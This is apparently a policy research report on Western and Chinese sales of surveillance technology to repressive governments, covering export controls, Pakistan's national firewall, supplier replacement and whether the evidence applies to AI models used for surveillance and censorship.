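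| Dell | Promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" for police in 2019; sold storage and software, with its then subsidiary VMware, to police and their data suppliers in Tibet and Xinjiang as late as 2022 | Says it checks carefully that it complies with US export controls |
| Nvidia | Worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to cameras, until US sanctions | Says it does not currently work with Chinese police; did not address the past |
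| Thermo Fisher | Marketed DNA kits to police as designed for the Chinese population, including Uyghurs and Tibetans | Stopped sales in Xinjiang in 2021 and Tibet in 2024; says the kits cannot tell specific ethnic groups apart |
| Seagate | Said in 2022 that it sold hard drives made for AI video systems that help police "control key persons" | Says it obeys all relevant laws |

AP's broadest conclusion is that American firms "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. The blueprints and contracts support this well for the police databases and networks of the 2000s, but less well for today's system, because Chinese companies have since extended the American technology and in some cases replaced it. Much of what the American firms sold was also ordinary equipment, such as servers and hard drives, that any large organisation might buy. But several companies can't easily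 claim they didn't know its purpose, since their sales material used the party's own phrases for suppressing protest, such as "stability maintenance".

Firms from other democracies had also been keen to sell surveillance technology to China. When China's police ministry held its first security trade show, exhibitors came from 16 countries, including the United States, Israel, France, Germany and Japan. The Canadian company Nortel supplied technology for intercepting calls and filtering the internet, according to the Lowy Institute's *Digital authoritarianism not just a China problem*.

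The US government helped make some of the sales. *The U.S. keeps warning about China's surveillance tech threat* (Burke, Kang and Tau, 2025) found that the Commerce Department's export-promotion arm introduced American sellers to Chinese security agencies for more than a decade. In 2007 the department charged $35 for a webinar on how to enter the Chinese security market. Washington had banned exports of police equipment to China after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, but the ban mostly covered simple goods such as helmets and batons. Regulators warned sex shops not to ship novelty handcuffs to China but broadly allowed technology companies to sell servers and software to the Chinese police.

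The sales also helped China become today's largest exporter of surveillance AI. Valentin Weber, who wrote one of the NED reports on Chinese exports, told Kang that China's own capability had been "close to zero". China might well have built a similar system without American help, but probably more slowly. The United States led in this technology in the 2000s, but the Chinese police still obtained it.

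#### Is American technology still reaching them?

In November 2025, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP warned in *The CCP's Escalating Assault on Democracy and Human Rights* that China had sought access to advanced American and allied technology for use in repression, and that recent changes to export controls had put national security at risk. The trade publication Biometric Update presented this as a finding about current sales in *Report finds US technology still flowing into China's surveillance system*, but the Democrats' report is weaker evidence than that headline suggests. Its chapters on surveillance describe China's systems and plans, and its passage on American technology recommends tighter controls without listing sellers or contracts.

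AP has better evidence that some trade continues. Thermo Fisher and Seagate promoted products to Chinese police at events in 2025, and Nvidia and Intel chips remained critical to police systems. Contracts to maintain older IBM, Dell, Cisco and Microsoft equipment were common, but they were often with third parties. Such contracts don't prove that the original manufacturers still sell to the police.

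### Cameras and American restraint

For cameras and other surveillance AI, the evidence for CONTRAST is stronger. American firms sold much less of it to less democratic countries than to mature democracies, and some of these firms published limits on whom they would sell to. If American firms had sold all the world's surveillance AI to the same mix of customers, autocracies would have received a smaller share of it.

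But that record probably leaves out a good deal, because a count of surveillance AI deals tends to miss the chips, hard drives and cloud services inside other companies' products. Hikvision and Dahua, which have been under US sanctions since 2019, advertise surveillance systems running on Amazon's cloud to foreign customers. Hikvision also says customers can run one of its platforms on Microsoft's cloud, though Microsoft denies providing services to the company. A foreign buyer of these systems would appear in the data as a customer of China alone.

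American restraint is also weak evidence of how other countries' firms behave. Those firms made most of the surveillance AI deals in less democratic countries, and firms tied to Israel and Europe led spyware sales to autocracies.

### Did sanctions, lawsuits and exposure change sales?

Sanctions have had the clearest effect. American sales to China's surveillance system slowed considerably from 2019, after public outrage and US sanctions over Xinjiang. But by then the authorities there had already used American technology in a campaign that sent around a million people to camps and prisons, and Chinese companies could make much of the equipment themselves.

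The US blacklisted the spyware firm NSO in 2021, after 16 media outlets investigated a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had selected. The blacklisting pushed NSO close to bankruptcy, but its Pegasus spyware remained in use, as the Serbian infections show. Feldstein and Kot saw no clear sign that action against particular firms had reduced demand.

A company can stop selling without disabling what it has already sold. In March 2021 Cellebrite said it would stop selling to Russia, but three months later the Russian authorities used its tools to open the iPhone of the activist Andrey Pivovarov, according to a summary by the security site ThreatCluster. IBM's break with Landasoft likewise did not remove the copied software from Xinjiang.

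Lawsuits over surveillance exports have had very different results. WhatsApp sued NSO for attacking its service and won about $167 million in damages, although the court later reduced the sum, as gm0stache notes in a post on Citizen Lab's work. Falun Gong members sued Cisco in 2011, alleging that Chinese police had identified and tortured them using technology that Cisco had customised, but they never got a trial. On 23 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) explains. The ruling bars courts from creating new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that let foreigners sue in American courts over breaches of international law. It also rules out suits for aiding and abetting under a separate law on torture.

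Scheffer argues in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that some companies may now see a profit in helping repressive governments. Scheffer, a former US war crimes ambassador, had supported the plaintiffs in a brief to the court. He notes that victims can still try suing in state or foreign courts. Only 52 of the 300 federal suits brought under the statute by 2022 had succeeded. The practical loss may therefore be smaller than he suggests, but companies no longer face the risk of losing such a suit.

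Even so, China lacks these checks. American reporters exposed American companies, members of Congress questioned them, and some of the companies changed what they sold. Thermo Fisher's website still carried its wording about Uyghurs and Tibetans in August 2025, and the company removed it only after AP got in touch. By contrast, Beijing is not known to have acted on the report that Huawei staff had helped Ugandan police spy on Bobi Wine. This evidence supports a weaker version of CONTRAST, in which democracies also sell to autocrats but are more likely to stop once someone exposes the sales.

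### Policy since 2025

The US government has mostly loosened its export controls since 2025. In August 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain advanced chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. A 2024 proposal to restrict exports of facial recognition to foreign police and intelligence agencies had already stalled after business groups objected. In the Cisco case, the Justice Department sided with Cisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*. AP reported that, after its investigation, Senator Josh Hawley said Congress would eventually have to subpoena technology companies.

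Cloud computing is the exception. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could rent them through American cloud services. Between September 2024 and October 2025 Congress considered four proposals to close this gap, and all four failed after more than 100 lobbyists tried to influence them. In November 2026 a new rule began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule covers computing power in general, so it does not affect sales of cameras, DNA kits or police software.

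The clearest tightening of European export controls was the fall in licence approvals before 2020. The European Parliament's spyware inquiry later got little help from national governments, and some refused to cooperate at all. European countries have since joined the Pall Mall initiative, a diplomatic effort against the misuse of spyware. But Citizen Lab's *Submission to the UN Working Group on the Use of Mercenaries* (2026) found that accountability was still lacking and urged states to stop relying on private firms for digital operations.

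### One rule for every supplier

Feldstein argues for restricting both democratic and autocratic suppliers because governments with money deliberately avoid depending on one supplier. A rule aimed only at China would leave a customer like Saudi Arabia with many other suppliers. He wants penalties for companies that knowingly sell harmful products to repressive regimes. He and Kot later proposed that European governments adopt their own version of the US Entity List, and that the US government ban exports of phone-extraction tools until it has stricter licensing.

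The main objection to export restrictions is that most surveillance technology has harmless uses. Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Obama and began drafting a rule on surveillance equipment in 2016, told AP that 99 per cent of the uses of cameras and facial recognition are benign. He said a ban on cameras that can read a face would "blow up international trade". His colleagues found the draft rule too complicated, and it never took effect. Technology companies also argue that restrictions would push China to develop its own supply.

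Both objections are much stronger for cameras than for spyware. A city can use cameras to manage traffic, but Pegasus is designed solely to break into phones. China is also a minor exporter of spyware, so democracies could restrict most of the commercial supply by agreeing among themselves. Cheaper hacking tools would remain available, including free ones online, but Feldstein and Kot argue that forcing governments such as Egypt's to use cruder spyware would still be an improvement.

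## When one supplier is shut out, do buyers find another?

Governments that lose a supplier of surveillance technology can often find another. In Pakistan, the best-documented case, this took less than a year. But few cases are documented, and the evidence is biased towards successful replacements because they leave contracts that journalists can find.

The answer matters for CONTRAST in both directions. If a Chinese company will make any sale that an American one refuses, the refusal protects nobody. If a European company would have made a sale that went to China, then China's presence in the market did little additional harm. A simple formula expresses this:

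net effect = sales blocked × share not replaced × effect per sale

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that export controls stop 100 contracts, but other sellers fill 70 of them with equivalent products. The controls then prevent only 30 purchases. If each contract would have let a government block 1,000 more websites, the controls keep 30,000 websites open rather than 100,000.

However, replacements may work better or worse than the originals. If the 70 replacements worked only half as well, governments would block 35,000 websites, compared with 100,000 without the controls. If they worked 50 per cent better, governments would block 105,000, so the controls would have increased the number of blocked websites.

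The share not replaced also depends on how many sellers are left. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of being willing and able to take a contract, independently of the others. The chance that none takes it is 12.5 per cent (0.5³) with three sellers left and 50 per cent with one. The first company to refuse therefore achieves little, and each further refusal achieves more. Camera buyers usually have many sellers left, even without China and the United States, but probably far fewer companies can filter a whole country's internet traffic.

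### Pakistan's national firewall

In 2018 Pakistan's telecoms regulator invited bids for a "Web Monitoring System" to block websites across the country. The first version used deep packet inspection equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) used trade records to trace Sandvine's shipments to three Pakistani firms with a history of working for the government. The regulator wanted the system to search the web for keywords and block "immoral" content. The technology could not yet do that well, but it did block websites, according to Amnesty's *Shadows of Control* (2025), a set of slides about the investigation.

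Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) attributes the departure to pressure from US sanctions, but the US did not add Sandvine to its Entity List until February 2024. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025) attributes the departure to growing scrutiny of the company's work in Pakistan. Sandvine may have expected the listing, but it left mainly because of public pressure.

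Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, took over in the same year. Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall, founded the company in 2018 to sell similar technology. Most of what outsiders know about Geedge comes from leaked internal files that activists published in September 2025. According to an internal document dated 8 December 2023, the new Pakistani system was at four sites, including two telephone exchanges and a landing station for undersea cables. The system then held about 650,000 web addresses.

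The early version of Geedge's system ran partly on Sandvine's hardware. A Hamson, one of the Pakistani firms that had received Sandvine's shipments, helped install and maintain the system. Sandvine, now called AppLogic Networks, told the Globe and Mail that it was not aware of Geedge and that any reused hardware was off-the-shelf equipment with no special capability. That may be true, but off-the-shelf hardware is also the easiest kind for a new supplier to reuse.

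The table shows who supplied the main parts of the firewall and of a separate system for intercepting phone calls and messages, according to Amnesty.

| Part | Supplier | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| First filtering system | Sandvine (Canada) | The company left in 2023, and Geedge reused some of its hardware |
| Current filtering system | Geedge (China) | In use since 2023 |
| Equipment for tapping fibre-optic cables | Niagara Networks (United States) | Carried over from the first system |
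| Software that manages Geedge's licences | Thales (France) | Part of the current system |
| Phone and message interception | Utimaco (Germany), through Datafusion (United Arab Emirates) | Trade records show shipments from 2014 to 2024 |

Sandvine withdrew, but nobody had shut out the suppliers of the interception system, which can monitor more than four million people at once. So the surveillance apparatus still contained parts from several other Western companies.

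The new firewall also gave Pakistan's authorities the ability to see which phone and SIM card someone used to visit a website, block virtual private networks (VPNs, which people use to get around censorship), read unencrypted email and insert spyware into unencrypted web traffic. The change of supplier may not explain all of this. The second system was five years newer than the first, and Sandvine might have sold Pakistan an upgrade if it had stayed. The US government has also linked Sandvine's products to the misuse of spyware.

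Pakistan's firewall blocks many websites. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, tried to reach a million of the world's most popular websites from inside several countries. They found 19,406 blocked in Pakistan, compared with 1,713 in Myanmar, another Geedge customer, and 86 in Algeria. Without the same test from when Pakistan used Sandvine, we can't tell how much blocking Geedge added.

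On this evidence, Pakistan fully replaced what Sandvine had supplied for its firewall, and Geedge's replacement may have been better. Pakistan might also have switched to Geedge even if Sandvine had wanted to stay, in which case Sandvine's withdrawal made no difference.

### Geedge's other customers

The leaked files show that Geedge also had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar, and with another government listed as A24. InterSecLab, a research group that analysed more than 100,000 of the documents, could not identify that government. Ethiopia and Myanmar are listed as E21 and M22, so A24 may be a country whose name begins with A.

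The Globe and Mail reports that Geedge sold Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar technology they had not had before. In Myanmar, where Geedge began work two years after the 2021 military coup, its equipment reportedly monitors as many as 81 million connections at once, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall*. Of Geedge's four identified foreign customers, only Pakistan is known to have been replacing a Western supplier.

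In the other three countries, China's presence probably did make a difference. A company from elsewhere might still have sold them a national firewall if Geedge had not, but nobody has documented a rival offer.

Geedge itself depended on foreign hardware. A Taiwanese company, ADLINK, shipped it 1,708 network appliances in 2019 and 2020, which ended up running Kazakhstan's system, according to a summary of InterSecLab's later research in *MADLink (Mandarin Translation) is Live* (2026). Governments outside China might have slowed this sale by controlling exports of the hardware, although Geedge could probably have found other servers. In Pakistan, trade records and screenshots suggest that Geedge's software ran on Chinese servers.

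### Company bans in the trade data

The only statistical clue about whether buyers replace a lost supplier is a test by Beraja and colleagues that used only deals up to 2017, before three of the 23 American firms in their data announced sales bans. China's bias towards autocracies and weak democracies was already 16.6 percentage points in those deals, compared with 22.2 for the whole period, so the bans probably did not cause it.

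An increase of 5.6 points could be a sign of some replacement, but each estimate has a standard error of about 10 points, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

American companies also had few such sales to give up. They made about 42 deals with less democratic countries in 14 years, while Chinese companies made about 114. If all of those American deals had gone to Chinese companies, China's total would have risen by just over a third. The three companies with bans presumably made only some of the 42 deals, and the data can't show whether the customers they turned away bought from Chinese companies instead.

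### What export controls cover

Through the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In 2013 they added internet-monitoring systems and software connected with hacking tools. Each government still sets its own rules and decides which exports to license. The entry for internet monitoring exempts equipment designed to manage network quality, and companies often sell deep packet inspection for that purpose.

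Pakistan's Western suppliers come from Canada, the United States, France and Germany, which all belong to the arrangement. China and the United Arab Emirates do not. Russia is a member and, because decisions are made by consensus, can block additions to the lists.

The European Union went further when it revised its dual-use regulation in 2021. National authorities can now require a licence for unlisted surveillance equipment if the buyer might use it for internal repression or serious human rights abuses. Exporters who learn of such a use through their own checks must tell the authorities. But the rule applies only to equipment specially designed for covert surveillance, so it fits phone interception tools much better than street cameras.

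The effect of export licensing is hard to judge from outside. Utimaco's interception software reached Pakistan through a company in the United Arab Emirates. The German government refused to answer questions in parliament about export licences for the two companies, so it is unclear whether German officials ever considered how Pakistan would use the software.

The US Entity List limits what American companies may sell to a listed firm, but not what that firm may sell to others. Hikvision and Dahua could therefore still sell cameras to any government that wanted them after Washington listed the two companies in 2019. NSO's customers could likewise keep using Pegasus after Washington listed NSO in 2021. A listing should work best on a company that needs American parts or cares about its reputation in Western markets.

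Sandvine seems to have been such a company. The US government removed it from the Entity List in October 2024, eight months after adding it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024) explains that Sandvine had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more. Few other controls on surveillance exports have changed a company's behaviour so quickly.

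When a supplier leaves a country, its equipment may stay behind. Sandvine had promised to leave Egypt by the end of 2025. In early 2026, the digital rights group Access Now complained in a statement, *From Sandvine to AppLogic Networks*, that the company had neither confirmed a complete exit nor explained how it would prevent abuse of the equipment still there.

Those 56 countries would make a much better test of replacement than Pakistan alone. Researchers could check what each one bought after Sandvine left, how long it took and whether censorship fell in the meantime. They would also find the governments that bought nothing, which a leak from a replacement supplier can't reveal.

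A listing also applies only to the companies it names. The first Trump administration sanctioned CEIEC, which had exported firewall technology to Venezuela and is a subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation. Amnesty's trade records show that another subsidiary, ELINC China, later shipped servers to a Pakistani firm. Similar servers appear in images of Pakistan's new firewall.

Kondi's *Monitoring the Frontier* (2026) found the same problem inside China. The report, published by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, uses government and corporate records to map surveillance purchases in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Kondi concludes that the procurement networks there are designed to stay ahead of sanctions and export controls. Police forces buy largely through domestic distributors, especially China's three biggest telecoms companies,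 and Hikvision and Uniview remain major manufacturers despite US sanctions.

Kondi argues that China's growing domestic industry increasingly limits the effect of sanctions on named manufacturers, and recommends also targeting distributors and end users. These findings are about China, which has the world's largest surveillance industry. Ethiopia or Myanmar could not replace a foreign supplier with a domestic one as easily, so controls might work better against them, provided that Chinese companies did not supply them either.

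### Russian suppliers

Russia gives some buyers another option, mainly for intercepting communications. Its interception system, SORM, gives the FSB security service access to the traffic on Russian phone and internet networks. The main developer is Citadel, a group of companies, according to Meduza's *He helped build the surveillance system the FSB uses* (2026), an interview with a programmer who left Russia in 2025 with an archive of technical documents.

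Polyakova and Meserole (2019) warned that Russia, like China, had begun to export its model of digital control. An Oxford working paper, *The Worldwide Web of Chinese and Russian Information Controls*, found that Russian controls had spread within the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, while Chinese controls had spread more easily along the Belt and Road. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, so it could probably turn to one supplier if the other withdrew.

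This pattern suggests where Russian companies could replace others, but it doesn't show that they have. Former Soviet republics inherited similar security services and laws, and might have chosen Russian equipment even if every Western company had competed for the contract.

Russia is now seeking more of this business. In *Russian Cyber*, Soldatov and Borogan (2026) describe a campaign to win contracts central to foreign governments' cyber programmes, and argue that Vladimir Putin's summit with Donald Trump and Xi Jinping has strengthened the campaign. But a Russian replacement may be worse than the original if critics of Uganda's Russian vehicle-tracking system are right.

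### What a withdrawal can cost the buyer

Switching suppliers may still cost a buyer money. Pakistani media reported that in November 2023 the government redirected an initial 5 billion rupees (about $18 million) from a technology research fund to a digital infrastructure programme. If that money paid for the new firewall, as Amnesty suggests, Sandvine's withdrawal may have been expensive for Pakistan, though the government would presumably have spent some of the money on an upgrade anyway.

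The Safe Philippines project is a clearer example of a buyer that went without. The interior department dropped the project after its Chinese loan came too late. This shows that a government can have a signed contract for a system and still fail to find a quick substitute when the financing falls through. Poorer countries that depend on Chinese loans may be in a similar position. No supplier had refused to sell, however, so the case doesn't test export controls.

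How much a buyer loses also depends on whether the product needs regular support. A camera works for years after its maker leaves, but a firewall needs frequent updates because VPN developers keep changing their software to avoid detection. Geedge's customers can ask for new features, which the company then offers to all its clients, and some parts of its system run on computers in China. If Geedge withdrew, its customers would probably first lose the ability to block new VPNs, while their lists of banned websites kept working.

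The French company Thales might have similar power over Geedge. Amnesty says that Geedge's software won't run without the Thales component that manages its licences. If so, Thales could perhaps disable firewalls in several countries by withdrawing it. Thales says that Geedge's software doesn't depend on its product, according to an excerpt from the news site Follow the Money in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025). Even if Amnesty is right, Geedge's engineers could probably write a substitute, since managing licences is much simpler than inspecting a country's internet traffic.

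The leak may make future replacements easier. The files include source code for Geedge's firewall. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) describe this as the first leak of its kind for a commercial deep packet inspection system. They expect their analysis to help developers of tools for evading censorship. But the Georgetown article warns that other governments may try to copy the software. A government could do so without Geedge's permission, but it would still need servers, access to its telecoms networks and skilled engineers.

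## Does evidence from cameras and networks carry over to advanced AI?

Evidence from cameras and networks carries over reasonably well to AI that companies sell as a product. It hardly carries over to a state whose AI gives it overwhelming power over other countries. The MEANS premise of the racing argument covers both cases.

Most of the export data end before governments could buy language models that read and write fluently, or AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Newer AI can do some of the analysis that many buyers of the older systems lacked the staff to do.

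### Software that does the analysts' work

Weber points out that East Germany's security officers had to sift through their recordings by hand. Facial recognition removed only part of that labour. It could find a face in a crowd, but somebody still had to read the person's messages, work out who their friends were and decide whether any of it mattered.

Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic found people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran using its language model Claude for surveillance. In Mali, a consultant to the security authorities used it to build a system that takes data from mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people. A Chinese intelligence office for religious affairs replaced "many teams of analysts" with a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month. Claude also rated the political sensitivity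 of social media posts for Chinese officials and picked out people for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring.

These cases show what is possible, but not how common it is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), rather than typical ones. It also sees only what people do with its own models. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient but not fundamentally changing whom governments target.

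By a rough estimate, a small language model could read every message sent in Venezuela for about $6,750 a day, or $2.5 million a year. This assumes that each of the country's roughly 27 million people sends 50 messages a day, that each message is 50 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), and that the model costs 10 cents per million tokens. The country's existing surveillance apparatus cost over $1 billion, according to DFRLab's *Watch the Watchers* (2026). The government would still have to obtain the messages, many of them encrypted, and send officers to act on the results.

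In the older estimates, Huawei's technology increased arrests for political posts less than it increased internet shutdowns. Language models can now help find a post and identify its author, so those estimates may understate how much newer systems would increase arrests, provided the police have enough officers to make them.

*The party’s AI*, an ASPI study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), found that many Chinese police bureaus had announced they were adding the Chinese language model DeepSeek to their systems. Hangzhou connected it to the "City Brain" that combines the city's data. In Anhui province, software reportedly cut the time prosecutors spent reviewing cases by 50 to 70 per cent. But the researchers judged that generative AI was still at a fairly early stage in these police systems, and they warned that officials and vendors both have reason to exaggerate.

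AI hasn't replaced human censors in China either. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers, which often offered only 3,000 to 6,000 yuan ($420 to $840) a month. Employers wanted people with "political acumen" who could recognise satire and coded speech. A foreign government would need similar people who knew its own language and politics. DeepSeek and most other Chinese commercial models also handled Uyghur and Tibetan poorly, because so few customers would pay for those languages. Models have improved since, so human reviewers may already be less necessary and the language gap smaller.

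### The autocrat's calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that systems for predicting dissent have a weakness that better engineering can't remove. Any such system gives people a risk score, and the government must choose the score at which it acts. A low threshold catches innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. The problem is worst when real opponents are rare.

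In a hypothetical country of 27 million people, 2,700 are organising protests. With a low threshold, the system catches 90 per cent of the organisers but flags 1 per cent of everyone else. With a high threshold, it catches half the organisers and flags 0.05 per cent of everyone else.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers flagged | 2,430 | 1,350 |
| Organisers missed | 270 | 1,350 |
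| Other people flagged | about 270,000 | about 13,500 |
| Organisers as a share of everyone flagged | 0.9% | 9% |

Citizens make the errors worse by wearing masks, using coded language and moving from public posts to private chats. Local officials also have reason to manipulate the figures, because their superiors judge them on keeping order. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that China's government therefore swings between tightening control at sensitive moments and abruptly loosening it after a backlash, a cycle they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is the end of the "zero covid" policy. Protests spread across China in November 2022, and on 7 December Beijing announced its most sweeping easing of the restrictions.

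The arithmetic is correct, but a better model can reduce both kinds of error at once, even if it never eliminates them. Software might also do a second check that a police force with few analysts can't, by compiling a file on each of the 270,000 people and discarding most of the mistakes. False alarms hurt a government only if people can push back. People may also fear a system because they think it can do things it can't, as with Venezuela's fatherland card.

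The covid example fits the theory only loosely, because most of the restrictions were lockdowns, which weren't based on predictions about individuals. Ryan and colleagues also report that police traced some of the protesters who had covered their faces, then visited them at home. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can make repression cheaper, faster and more precise, at least in the short run. They argue convincingly that it won't give autocrats complete control, but an autocrat can gain a great deal even from a system that is often wrong.

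### What a supplier can cut off

A camera maker has little power over a camera after selling it. A company that hosts a language model on its own computers receives every request, so it can refuse some of them, watch for abuse and close accounts. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its maker can't see or stop what they do.

American companies do use these powers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT to design a system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data, but no ideas for collecting it. It also refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help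 Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

Innocent-looking requests are harder to catch. The makers of a tool that supposedly reported on protests in the West to Chinese security services used OpenAI's models to debug code and write sales material, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes another user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to give early warning of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. OpenAI banned the account but could not confirm that anyone had built the system. It thought individual users, rather than large institutions, were adopting its models.

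Anthropic likewise banned every account it had tied to the surveillance operations, but Klein told Axios that some users then moved to open models. Mali's government ended up running its platform locally on other companies' models. Such replacement can happen much faster with models than with equipment. Pakistan needed contractors, servers and several months to replace its Canadian firewall, while a government with suitable computers can download a new model in hours. Many operators don't have to switch because they already use different models for different parts of their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes.

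The replacement would also be nearly as good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. If that gap holds for surveillance work, a government completely cut off from the leading companies' models would be set back only about three months.

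The gap may not matter for much of this work. None of Anthropic's surveillance cases involved its most powerful models. A government doesn't need the world's best AI to read its citizens' messages, so it matters less which country has the best AI. Computing power could matter more, since analysing video from thousands of cameras takes far more chips than reading text.

Leads might not always be this short. Anthropic has alleged that Chinese companies trained their models on Claude's answers, and it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, according to WDEZ. Anthropic competes with these companies, but if its accusations are right, Chinese developers have been keeping up partly by learning from the leader's product, and better protection against this might lengthen the lead.

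### Censorship inside exported models

A Chinese AI model can carry political content abroad, which a camera can't. Under a 2025 national standard, models must refuse at least 95 per cent of test questions on forbidden topics and fewer than 5 per cent of those on permitted topics. One question set based on the standard lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

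Ryan and colleagues tested whether such rules affect how models describe pictures. They showed four Chinese and two American models about 200 images, most of them on 12 sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, with some harmless images for comparison. They asked for a description and an explanation in English and in two forms of written Chinese, and ran each test three times. They also tested two of the Chinese models, Qwen and GLM, both through American hosts and through the makers' own services. The table shows where they found signs of censorship.

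| Model and host | Refusals in English | Refusals in Chinese | Sensitive details left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, American host | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen, Alibaba's service | Yes | Yes | Not assessed |
| GLM, American host | No | No | Yes |
| GLM, its maker's service in Singapore | Yes | Yes | Not assessed |
| ChatGPT | No | No | No |
| Gemini | No | No | No |

Some of the censorship is therefore in the hosting service, and a user can avoid it by running the model elsewhere, but the rest is in the model itself. ChatGPT wasn't entirely open either, since it would not identify the former Chinese president Hu Jintao in a photograph, probably because of OpenAI's privacy rules.

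The models' answers depended heavily on the language of the question. Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, and Qwen both described a picture of a protest about Xinjiang in fairly balanced terms when asked in English, and mentioned alleged repression. Both repeated government talking points when asked in Traditional Chinese. Chinese speakers abroad would therefore encounter much more of this censorship than a user in Nairobi who writes in English.

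The test may overstate how often ordinary users see responses that reflect Chinese rules, because the researchers told each model its name and developer, which they say often drew out such responses. An app built on Qwen might not give the model that information, and a developer who downloads the model can retrain it to answer more freely. Nobody has yet shown that using these models changes people's opinions.

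Censoring these topics protects the Chinese Communist Party's reputation. It wouldn't help a foreign president silence local critics unless someone retrained the model with that president's own list of topics. Exported censorship therefore looks more like Beijing protecting its regime abroad than spreading its political system. Ryan and colleagues describe a state laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that seems to fit the same pattern. It aims to monitor opinion in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, in China and in countries along the Belt and Road.

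### Venezuela's agreement with iFlytek

Venezuela may become an early foreign buyer of language models for surveillance. In July 2025 its government signed a memorandum of understanding with iFlytek, a Chinese AI company whose language model 89 Chinese judicial bodies were using by late 2024. Infobae's *Un informe reveló cómo Venezuela busca sumar inteligencia artificial china* (2026) describes the memorandum as the first known Venezuelan agreement to acquire Chinese AI rather than just hardware. ASPI's *Warning signals* (2026) warns that the country is "poised to quickly acquire" AI surveillance tools.

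| Stage | What is known |
|---|---|
| Installed | Thousands of cameras, some with facial recognition; a welfare database with about 20 million users; phone interception |
| Signed | The memorandum with iFlytek |
| Intended | Officials have publicly stated that they want to use Chinese AI for security and surveillance |
| Possible, according to ASPI | Automated censorship, and databases joined together to give each person a risk profile |
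| Not found | Public evidence of Chinese AI operating in the surveillance system |

The details of the installed equipment come from Puyosa and Azpúrua's (2026) fact sheet for the US Congress, *Venezuela’s Digital Repression and Surveillance System*. ASPI said it found no such evidence, according to Cyber Daily's *Venezuela could become test case for Chinese AI surveillance, report warns* (2026). This seems to contradict the fact sheet, which describes AI-enabled cameras in a system that Chinese vendors maintain, but ASPI presumably means the newer language models.

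The purpose of the agreement is also less clear than the warnings suggest. According to Prensa Latina's *China and Venezuela strengthen artificial intelligence alliance* (2025), the stated subjects of then vice-president Delcy Rodríguez's visit to iFlytek in April 2025 were oil and gas, health and education. Fundación Andrés Bello (2025) reports that an iFlytek executive talked about detecting "false information" at a later meeting. In Venezuela, that could easily mean criticism of the government.

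The iFlytek agreement is a memorandum, which is a weaker commitment than a contract, and even the Philippines' signed contract for cameras was never carried out. American pressure could also stop the agreement. American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and the United States installed Rodríguez as acting president. Washington has since demanded that she wind down China's presence in Venezuela. ASPI wants Washington to press her to cancel the iFlytek agreement as well, and reports that she has given no sign of dropping the plan.

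If the project goes ahead, its effect will be hard to measure because the existing system already works. Puyosa and Azpúrua link phone interception, online patrols and informers using messaging apps to 1,600 arrests after the 2024 presidential election. Language models would mainly help the security services combine information they already collect.

### Market share and overwhelming power

How far the export record applies to advanced AI depends on which kind of AI leadership a rival gains. If Chinese companies came to supply most of the AI that the world's governments use, the market would resemble the camera trade, in which companies look for customers and governments buy for their own reasons. The best forecast would then start from the earlier findings of moderately more repression in autocracies and little consistent effect in democracies.

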